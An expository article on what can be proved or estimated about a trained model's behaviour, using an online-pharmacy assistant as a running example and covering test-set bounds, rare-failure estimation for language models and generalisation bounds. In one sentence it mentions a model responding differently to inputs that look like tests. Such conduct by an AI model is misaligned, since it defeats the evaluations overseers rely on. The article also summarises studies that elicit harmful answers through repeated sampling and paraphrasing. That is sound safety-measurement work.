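# Guarantees on how far a trained model can deviate from its intended objective

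## What a guarantee about a trained model states

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a loss, a formula that gives each output a score (low for good outputs, high for bad ones), and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the average loss over a collection of examples is small. The algorithm is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The resulting function does well on the examples, but it may not do well on inputs that nobody has tried. A guarantee, as the term is used here, is a statement about those untried inputs that someone has proved or can assert with known confidence.

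Take an online pharmacy that trains a model to answer its customers' questions. It has n = 50,000 past questions, each with the answer that a member of staff gave. Write θ for the parameters, f (or f with subscript θ) for the model, x for a question, y for the staff answer and ℓ for the loss. In the simplest case ℓ is 0 if the model's answer agrees with the staff answer and 1 if it contradicts it. (For the training itself developers use a smoother loss, e.g. the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the staff answer, because gradient descent needs a slope to follow.) The training loss is the average over the 50,000 examples:

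$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The population loss is the expected loss on a new question from some stated distribution P:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Gradient descent reduces the training loss. The population loss is closer to what customers experience, provided that P describes the questions they send.

### Two gaps

The pharmacy's intended objective is for the model to give customers correct, understandable advice and send them to a doctor when they need one. The written loss instead scores the model on agreement with old staff answers. Some of those answers were wrong and others have gone out of date, and a model with a perfect score would reproduce both kinds. There would therefore be a gap between the intended objective and the written loss even if training worked perfectly. Because it doesn't, there is also a gap between the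 written loss and the model's behaviour.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss both the gap between a trained model and its written objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They call the belief that training produces a model with the lowest possible population loss the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they argue that it is false in any realistic setting. To describe the second gap, they suppose a function G that scores every possible model by how well it meets the developers' wishes. They point out that a bound on the population loss does not carry over to G, so a model can be nearly optimal on the written loss and still fall short on G by an amount that the mathematics does not limit.

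Suppose the intended objective were itself a loss U, and someone could show that U(f) and L(f) differ by at most c for every model f. Then a model within ε of the best population loss would be within ε + 2c of the best value of U. But proving a value for c would require writing U down, and the developers used L because they could not do that. Maier and colleagues doubt that a consistent U exists even for a single person, since experiments find systematic inconsistencies in people's preferences.

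### Splitting the excess loss

For the gap between written loss and behaviour there is a standard analysis, which goes back to Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. It compares four functions:

- f\*, which has the lowest population loss of all functions whatever;
- f_class, which has the lowest population loss among the functions that the chosen network can represent;
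- f_train, which has the lowest *training* loss among the functions that the network can represent;
- f_out, the model that the training run delivers.

Even f\* may have a loss above zero, as two pharmacists will sometimes answer the same question differently. The quantity of interest is therefore the excess over f\*, and it splits into three terms:

$$L(f_{out}) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(f_{out}) - L(f_{train})}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{L(f_{train}) - L(f_{class})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(f_{class}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

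Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent, estimation error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution, and optimisation error comes from stopping the algorithm at a point that does not minimise the training loss.

Maier and colleagues mark all three terms as non-negative and conclude that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds if and only if all three are zero. Approximation and estimation error are non-negative by definition, but optimisation error can be negative. The model f_train has the lowest training loss, whereas the term compares population losses, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes explicit. The model f_out can therefore be worse than f_train on the training examples and better on new questions.

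An example with one parameter shows this. Suppose the pharmacy predicts a parcel's delivery time with a single number w and uses squared error as the loss. The true mean is 3.0 days, but the sample average is 3.4. The training loss is lowest at w = 3.4, where the excess population loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Gradient descent starts at 0 and moves towards 3.4, but the developers stop it at 3.2, where the excess is 0.04. The approximation error is 0, the estimation error is 0.16 and the optimisation error is −0.12. If they had stopped at exactly 3.0, the optimisation error would have been −0.16 and the total would have been zero even though two of the three terms are not, so the "only if" fails too.

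The effect also occurs outside toy cases. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a linear model that outputs the probability of a yes/no label, with noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as examples. They prove that the excess population loss of gradient descent tends to zero as the sample grows if training stops at a well-chosen moment, but that the population loss goes to infinity if training runs to convergence. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which no developer knows, so the early-stopping result describes an ideally tuned run. The training loss in this problem has no finite minimiser (the weights grow forever), so strictly speaking f_train does not exist, and the comparison is with the limit of training. Although the result is about linear models,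 it leaves little doubt that a less thorough optimiser can reach a lower population loss.

The main conclusion of Maier and colleagues holds after a small correction to the argument. Since f_out is one of the functions that the network can represent, its population loss cannot be below that of f_class. The sum of estimation and optimisation error is therefore at least zero, even if one of them is negative, and the total excess is at least the approximation error. If the network cannot represent f\* exactly, the excess is positive. The claim that a given network cannot represent f\* is more a judgement than a theorem. Known results guarantee that networks can approximate broad classes of functions to any precision only when their size can grow without limit. Maier and colleagues infer that some error remains at any practical size, which is hard to dispute for a task like answering free-form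 questions. Even if the approximation error were zero, the model would be exactly optimal only if the other two errors were also zero or cancelled exactly.

We should therefore not expect exact optimality, and developers seldom aim for it. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) recounts Bottou and Bousquet's analysis of training under a limited computing budget, which favours minimising roughly over all the examples rather than precisely over fewer. The argument doesn't establish how large the excess is. A pharmacy model that gives one wrong answer in a billion above the unavoidable minimum violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and so does one that gives four in ten, but only the second should be switched off. The split doesn't provide a size either, because nobody can compute f\* or f_class for a real network.

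### Why theorems about convergence help little

*Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning* (2019) divides the problem differently. It measures optimisation error on the training loss, where the error cannot be negative, and treats the difference between the delivered model's population loss and its training loss as a separate term. Several well-known theorems concern optimisation error in this sense. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training simplifies as the layers of a network become infinitely wide. A fixed function of pairs of inputs, the kernel, then describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another, and under a condition on the kernel, gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the loss on the finite training set. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for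 Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a version for finite width. Gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero if no two examples coincide and the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples n, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between examples. They concede that the polynomial is large. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, cite n²⁴ as typical of such conditions, which for the pharmacy's 50,000 examples comes to more than 10¹¹² neurons per layer, constants aside. Their own condition, as *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lists it, has n⁸, or about 10³⁷. The required widths have since fallen a long way. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) needs a width that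 grows only with the logarithm of n, for shallow versions of the transformer, the architecture of current language models.

These theorems explain why a simple downhill method does not get stuck on such an irregular surface, which had been puzzling. As guarantees about a particular model they add very little, even where their conditions hold, because anyone who has the model and the training examples can measure the training loss. The pharmacy can run its 50,000 questions through the model and average the losses. It cannot measure the loss on future questions this way, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that their paper does not explicitly cover test data. Some newer work begins to address the population loss. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) describes a result of Boursier and Boyer that limits how far the gradient of the training loss can differ from that of the population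 loss, though in a linear regression setting.

### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Suppose the pharmacy advertises an assistant that is "99% accurate". This claim is too vague to use as a guarantee. A usable guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the model's answers to questions from the same source as September's contradict the current medicines handbook. This version specifies the quantity it bounds, the inputs it covers, the confidence level, and the objective, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

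Most statistical results bound an average loss, which can be low even if the model occasionally fails severely. Suppose each answer's loss is a severity score from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 means advice that could kill, and the population loss L is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative loss is at least c is at most L/c. The probability of a potentially lethal answer is therefore at most 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000, which allows a hundred such answers a year if the model is asked two million questions. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a model that scores 1,000 on one question in 20,000 and 0 on the rest has a population loss of exactly 0.05.

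A limit of L on average loss also allows failures to cluster. If one kind of question makes up a share p of the total, the average loss on those questions can be as high as L/p. Suppose the permitted error rate is one in 1,000, and one in 2,000 questions is about combining two particular medicines. The model could get every one of those questions wrong and make only half of its permitted errors. A worst-case bound, which limits the largest loss over a set of inputs, rules this out within the set, but its proof must cover every input in the set, including those nobody has tried.

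The choice of loss matters as much as the choice between average and maximum. In the logistic regression of Wu and colleagues, the population loss of a fully trained model grows without limit, while its share of wrong labels cannot exceed 100%. The share depends only on whether each label is right, whereas the loss also rises with the model's confidence in a wrong label. Either figure alone therefore describes the model very incompletely.

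A guarantee may cover inputs drawn at random from a distribution or every input in a set, such as all questions of up to 200 characters. If it covers a distribution, the bound no longer applies when the questions change, as they will when flu season starts. The model can also cause the change itself, because customers who learn that the assistant handles refunds well will send it more questions about refunds. Maier and colleagues discuss this as performativity.

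The pharmacy's sentence contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. The 1% is a limit on wrong answers. The 5% is the bound's failure probability, δ, which is the chance that the pharmacy drew an unrepresentative sample and the stated limit is false. A guarantee of this form is statistical. A strict guarantee has no δ, because its proof covers every case in the stated set. This distinction is separate from the one between average and worst case, since a statistical guarantee can bound the frequency of lethal answers as well as the average severity. It cannot rule out lethal answers, however, because a sufficiently rare failure can be missing from any sample. The probability in a guarantee may also come from a source other than sampling. In the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, it is over the random initial parameters, so it has no bearing on whether the customers in a test resemble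 those who will write next month.

The pharmacy's model could be judged by its agreement with past staff answers, its agreement with the handbook, or the health of the customer. A proof about one of these objectives doesn't cover the others unless someone also shows how they are related. The handbook is probably the best objective the pharmacy can use, because it is written down and a checker can compare answers with it. But if the handbook omits a dangerous drug interaction, an answer that follows it will still count as correct.

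## Testing the finished model on held-out cases

A direct way to learn about a model's population loss is to test the model on cases that weren't used to make it. Suppose the pharmacy collects another 10,000 questions with staff answers, sets them aside until training is over, and then runs the finished model on them. Each question yields a loss of 0 or 1. Since nobody used these questions to build or choose the model, the losses are independent draws of one random quantity, whose expected value is the population loss L(f). The pharmacy can therefore calculate how far its average loss can be from L(f) with the same mathematics a pollster would use for a poll of 10,000 random voters.

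### From a test average to a bound

Wassily Hoeffding published the standard inequality in 1963. Write L̂_test for the average loss on n held-out cases. The dangerous error is a test average that lies below the population loss by a margin ε or more. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of the total deviation, gives

$$P\big(L(f)-\hat L_{test}\ge \varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (L(f)-Z_i)}\big]\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$$

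where Z_i is the loss on case i. Independence turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, and Hoeffding proved that each of these is at most e^(λ²/8) when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test cases:

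$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L_{test}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.22 percentage points. If the model contradicts the staff on 3% of the test questions, its population error rate is at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes 40,000 questions.

The margin does not depend on the number of parameters, because the derivation uses only the losses. A model with ten weights and a model with a trillion get the same margin from the same 10,000 questions. However, the margin grows in proportion to the range of the losses. If the pharmacy scores severity from 0 to 1,000, the margin becomes a thousand times larger, about 12 severity points, which is useless for a model whose average severity should be 0.05.

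Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of losses between 0 and 1, and it is loose when errors are rare. For losses that are exactly 0 or 1, the number of errors K follows a binomial distribution, and Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934 to give an exact limit. Their upper limit is the error rate p at which K or fewer errors would have a probability of just δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta$$

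With 100 errors in 10,000 cases, this gives a limit of about 1.18%, compared with 2.22% from Hoeffding. The difference is largest when the test finds no errors. The equation then reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p is approximately ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If there are no failures in 3,000 cases, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, while Hoeffding's margin is still 2.2%. A single failure raises the exact limit to about 0.16%.

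### Choosing a model on the test set

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Suppose the pharmacy tests 20 checkpoints on its 10,000 questions and releases the one with the fewest errors. If all 20 have a true error rate of 5% and err on unrelated questions, their measured error rates will range from roughly 4.6% to 5.4% by chance. The pharmacy will pick the checkpoint that measured 4.6%, which understates its true error rate.

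The union bound fixes this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the pharmacy computes each of the k bounds with failure probability δ/k, then all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ, including the bound for the chosen checkpoint. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). The margin rises modestly, from 1.2 points to 1.7 for 20 checkpoints and to 2.2 for a thousand.

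This works only if the k candidates are fixed before anyone sees the test results. In practice, a developer sees a score, changes the training recipe and tests again, so the next model depends on the test set. If the developer learns only whether each new version beat the last one, k rounds of feedback can lead to at most 2^k different final models, and a union bound over all of them is still valid. Twenty rounds give a margin of 2.9 points, and a thousand give 18.7. These margins allow for a developer who uses every answer to fit the test set, so ordinary reuse probably does less damage. For a public benchmark that hundreds of teams have consulted, nobody knows k, so the formula can't be applied. Developers need a similar correction when they use the test set to choose a cut-off, such as a confidence score below which the assistant stays silent. The cleanest remedy is a fresh set of cases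 that developers use once.

### Conditions on the cases and the grader

The test cases must be independent. Suppose the pharmacy's 10,000 questions come from 500 customers who asked 20 each. A customer with an unusual illness contributes 20 related questions, and the model may fail on all of them. A safe calculation treats each customer's average as one case, so n = 500 and the margin is 5.5 points instead of 1.2.

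Language models normally choose their words at random, which complicates testing because the same prompt can get a different answer each time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives a model the same prompts many times and treats each answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. He presents independence as an approximation. Server-side effects, for example, can make answers fail together, and the computed uncertainty is then too small. His main comparison uses about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Ten thousand answers to one prompt determine the failure rate on that prompt precisely, but for a claim about prompts in general the sample size is still closer to 90.

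The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. A model that responds differently to inputs that look like tests can violate this condition even when the questions are representative.

The measured failure rate also depends on the grader. Broadwater counts an answer as a failure unless an automatic judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish counts alongside harmful advice, and a different list of labels would give a different rate. Grader errors matter more as failures get rarer. The true failure rate is at most the rate of flagged answers plus the rate of bad answers that the grader passes. If the pharmacy's grader passes one lethal answer per 100,000 questions, no number of tests without a flag can establish a failure rate below one in 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will produce about 3,000 flags in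 three million tests, and someone has to read them all to find any real failures.

### The cost of certifying rare failures

The rule of three also gives the number of test cases needed to support a strong claim. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical service with a billion queries a day.

| Failure rate to certify (95% confidence) | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
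| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 1 |

The model is also likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the limit. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a billion, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three billion tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about one in 28 billion.

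Aviation engineers met this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single test system would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, to show this. They concluded that testing could not establish reliability this high, and that running several independently written versions didn't solve the problem, because nobody could verify that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics. Someone whose only evidence is that a system has run for some period without failure should give roughly even odds that it will run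 as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after three million clean tests, the chance that the next billion answers will all be clean is 0.3%.

Language models are in one respect easier to test than flight software, since thousands of copies can answer questions at once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so three billion answers is a little over one day's traffic. It is harder to find three billion independent, realistic questions and a grader accurate enough to mark the answers, and to repeat this for each new version of the model. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate rare failure rates from far fewer samples.

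### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A failure can be rare because few users send the query that causes it, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to a common query. Ordinary test sets use one answer per query, so they are poor at measuring the second kind of rarity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five openly available chat models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

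An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its false alarms can greatly inflate counts of this kind. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would alone put 63% of the requests in the "at least one" column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer answers than that, at least among Olmo's, so most of Llama's increase is probably real.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of a bad answer to each test query, called the query's elicitation probability p, to forecast a model's behavior in a larger deployment. Among a thousand test queries, p may be negligible for most and noticeable for a few, and these few carry much of the risk. The paper forecasts the largest p among n future queries, where n is far larger than the number of test queries.

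The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ becomes a straight line, aψ + b, for large ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line implies

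$$-\ln Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a},\qquad a<0$$

For example, if the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst of 10,000 queries would have p of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the corresponding base models. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time.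 The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or more answers per query and searched them for a telling keyword. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

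These forecasts are useful but are not bounds. The forecast of the worst query was too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and kept the distribution of queries fixed, although real attackers adapt to the model. The straight line is also an assumption about queries that nobody has seen. If one customer in 50,000 uses a phrase that reliably sets off a dangerous answer, the ten worst of 1,000 test queries will most likely contain no sign of it.

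Angell and colleagues make a related forecast without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 requests, estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases, and predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions agreed well with the results, but they were tested only on a set 2.3 times as large as the one used to estimate F. The split was also apparently made at random over single paraphrases, so nearly every query in the larger set would have had other paraphrases of the same request in the smaller one. The effect of paraphrasing is perhaps the more important finding. For Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one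 in a million to 19%.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

All of these forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. Importance sampling is the classical way to make this cheaper. Fix one query, and let p(x) be the probability that the deployed model gives the answer x. Let h(x) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is μ = Σ p(x)h(x), with the sum over all possible answers. Now take a second model, the proposal, which gives the answer x with probability q(x) and fails more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

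$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

One can therefore sample answers from the proposal, weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), and average over all the samples. A failure that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the deployed model does gets a weight of 1/1000. The identity holds only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the deployed model can produce. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that its expected value is μ.

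Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000, and they report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The comparison is weakest for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. It leaves out queries for which plain sampling found no failure, and a plain estimate of one in 10,000 is based on a single harmful answer, so its exact 95% interval is wide, from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

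Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹. They chose mostly artificial events so that they could know the true probabilities. One such event is a given token (a word or piece of a word) appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes. Adding up the target token's probability at each step, until it first appears or the text ends, gives an unbiased estimate of how likely it is to appear, even from texts where it never does. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ texts to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%.

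Their study covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For 50-token texts and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The advantage shrank when an event could happen in more ways. For three given words in any order, the largest reduction in sampling was a factor of 196, and only 11 after including the work of preparing the proposal. A dangerous answer can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the results for single tokens probably overstate how well the method would work on dangerous answers.

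### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

Suppose the pharmacy's model can give a lethal answer to one question in two ways. It gives a wrong dose with probability one in a million and a wrong medicine with probability nine in a million, so μ is 10⁻⁵. The proposal produces the wrong dose half the time, but the wrong medicine only once in a billion answers. In a run of 1,000 samples, about 500 are wrong doses, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 3 × 10⁻⁸.

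The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, because its average over all possible runs is exactly 10⁻⁵. About one run in a million contains a wrong-medicine answer, whose weight is 9,000, and that run gives a "probability" of about 9. The true standard error is about 0.009, but nothing in the samples of a typical run indicates an error that large.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two things a proposal has to get right. Let r be the proposal's own failure rate and N the number of samples. Then

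$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where χ² measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix under the deployed model. Making failures common reduces the first term. The second can stay enormous, and samples from the proposal underestimate it most when the proposal is at its worst, since the neglected failures seldom appear among them. Yang and colleagues accordingly warn that observed weights cannot certify coverage of failures that nobody has observed.

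An unbiased estimate that is never negative does support a lower bound on μ. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate exceeds 20μ is at most 5%, so with 95% confidence μ is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Importance sampling can thus prove that a model is dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is safe without further knowledge of the proposal. If, say, one in ten samples comes from the deployed model instead, every possible failure has some chance of being sampled. However, only those samples can reveal failures that the proposal never produces. If none appear, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30/n on their probability, where n is the total number of samples. This is ten times the limit from plain testing with n samples.

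Liu and colleagues showed the effect of a missed region on a real but tiny model that writes children's stories. They prepared proposals to estimate how often a story exceeds a high toxicity score, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. At the original threshold, the estimate from the method of Angell and colleagues was within 3.2% of a reference from direct sampling. At the lowest threshold, it was 58% too low, and the estimate from another proposal-based method was 61% too low. The proposals had concentrated on the original, more extreme stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now also counted. The testers knew that the definition of failure had changed, but they would have no such warning if a proposal missed some failures from the start.

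Liu and colleagues' own method, the weighted ensemble, samples only from the deployed model. It generates many answers in parallel and stops at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious. Each answer starts with a weight of 1/1,000, so the suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01. The method draws 500 copies from that group, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and 500 from the rest, which share the remaining 0.99. Each copy then continues separately, and the final estimate is the total weight of the failures. Because resampling preserves each group's total weight, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the sorting is. In the experiment with the lowered threshold, one version of the method was only 1.2% off.

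The gains over plain sampling are small so far. On a story prompt with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best variant was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient. The spread over 40 runs was larger than the estimate. The reference probability is based on 13 toxic stories out of 1,048,576, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. A weighted ensemble can also miss dangerous answers that look harmless until their last sentence, because the sorting gives them few copies. A run that ends without a failure gives an estimate of zero, and the rule of three doesn't apply to it because the copies share their beginnings and are not independent.

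### Scoring the estimates

How should one compare methods that sometimes report zero? Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for reporting p̂ when the true probability is μ:

$$B(\mu\,|\,\hat p)=\int_{\mu}^{\hat p}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\epsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The penalty is zero only for the correct value, and the small constant ϵ keeps it finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ϵ, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α = 2.

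Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a given token the most likely next one, using transformers of one, two and four layers. Their own estimator was the most accurate at α = 1.5 on two of the three models and tied on the third, but at α = 2 an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Two importance-sampling methods that search over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no triggering input. The reference values came from more than four billion random inputs but were still uncertain, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in a sample of that size.

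When deciding whether to release a model, underestimating is the more serious error, which favours a high α and perhaps a method that tends to overestimate. But such a method still doesn't provide a failure probability δ. Testers observed its tendency to overestimate on tokens whose true probabilities they already knew, and it may not hold for a large model where those probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimator as a diagnostic, not a method of formal safety certification. Estimates computed from a network's weights without sampling call for the same caution, unless a proof limits their error.

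## Bounds computed from the training data

A held-out test uses answered questions that could have gone into training. Another option is to train on all of them and calculate a bound from the training loss. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to that loss, because gradient descent optimized the model for low loss on these same examples. A valid bound has to add a penalty that accounts for every model that training could have produced. For large networks, it is difficult to keep this penalty below 100%.

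### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one, then trained networks on the result with the same settings they used for the true labels. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.8% on test images, about what guessing would give. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.8% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

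Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. Regularisation (measures that discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy on true labels only from 85.8% to 89.1%, and several networks could still memorise random labels despite it.

Learning theory has two classical measures of this freedom. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class of yes/no classifiers is the largest d for which its classifiers can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in the plane can split some sets of three points in every possible way but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The corresponding bound on the error on new inputs is the training error plus a penalty of √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. The bound is useful only if n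 is much larger than d. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that can produce any labelling of n inputs with 2n parameters, plus one for each coordinate of an input, and modern networks usually have far more parameters than that.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on a given set of inputs. Toss a coin for each input to get a label σ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average over many rounds of tossing:

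$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

If the functions output +1 or −1, the result is 1 for a class that can match every sequence of tosses and close to 0 for a class that can do little better than chance. Writing 𝕽 for its average over samples, we have with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the class,

$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

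The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this complexity directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must be about 1 for the networks they trained, so the bound on the error rate is more than 100%.

A more sophisticated calculation of the same kind would not help, because a penalty that depends only on the class of networks and on the images is the same for true labels as for random ones. The training error is also zero in both cases, so the two networks get the same bound. The network trained on random labels is wrong about 90% of the time, so a correct bound must be at least that high. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, which is wrong only 14% of the time.

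### Restricting the class

VC and Rademacher bounds rely on uniform convergence. They limit the largest difference between training loss and population loss over all functions in a class at once. An obvious response to the random-label experiment is to choose a smaller class, such as the networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this type on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values. With sixteen times as much data, the error was 70% lower and the bound more than six times higher. (They updated the weights after every single example. With larger batches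 the bounds behaved better.)

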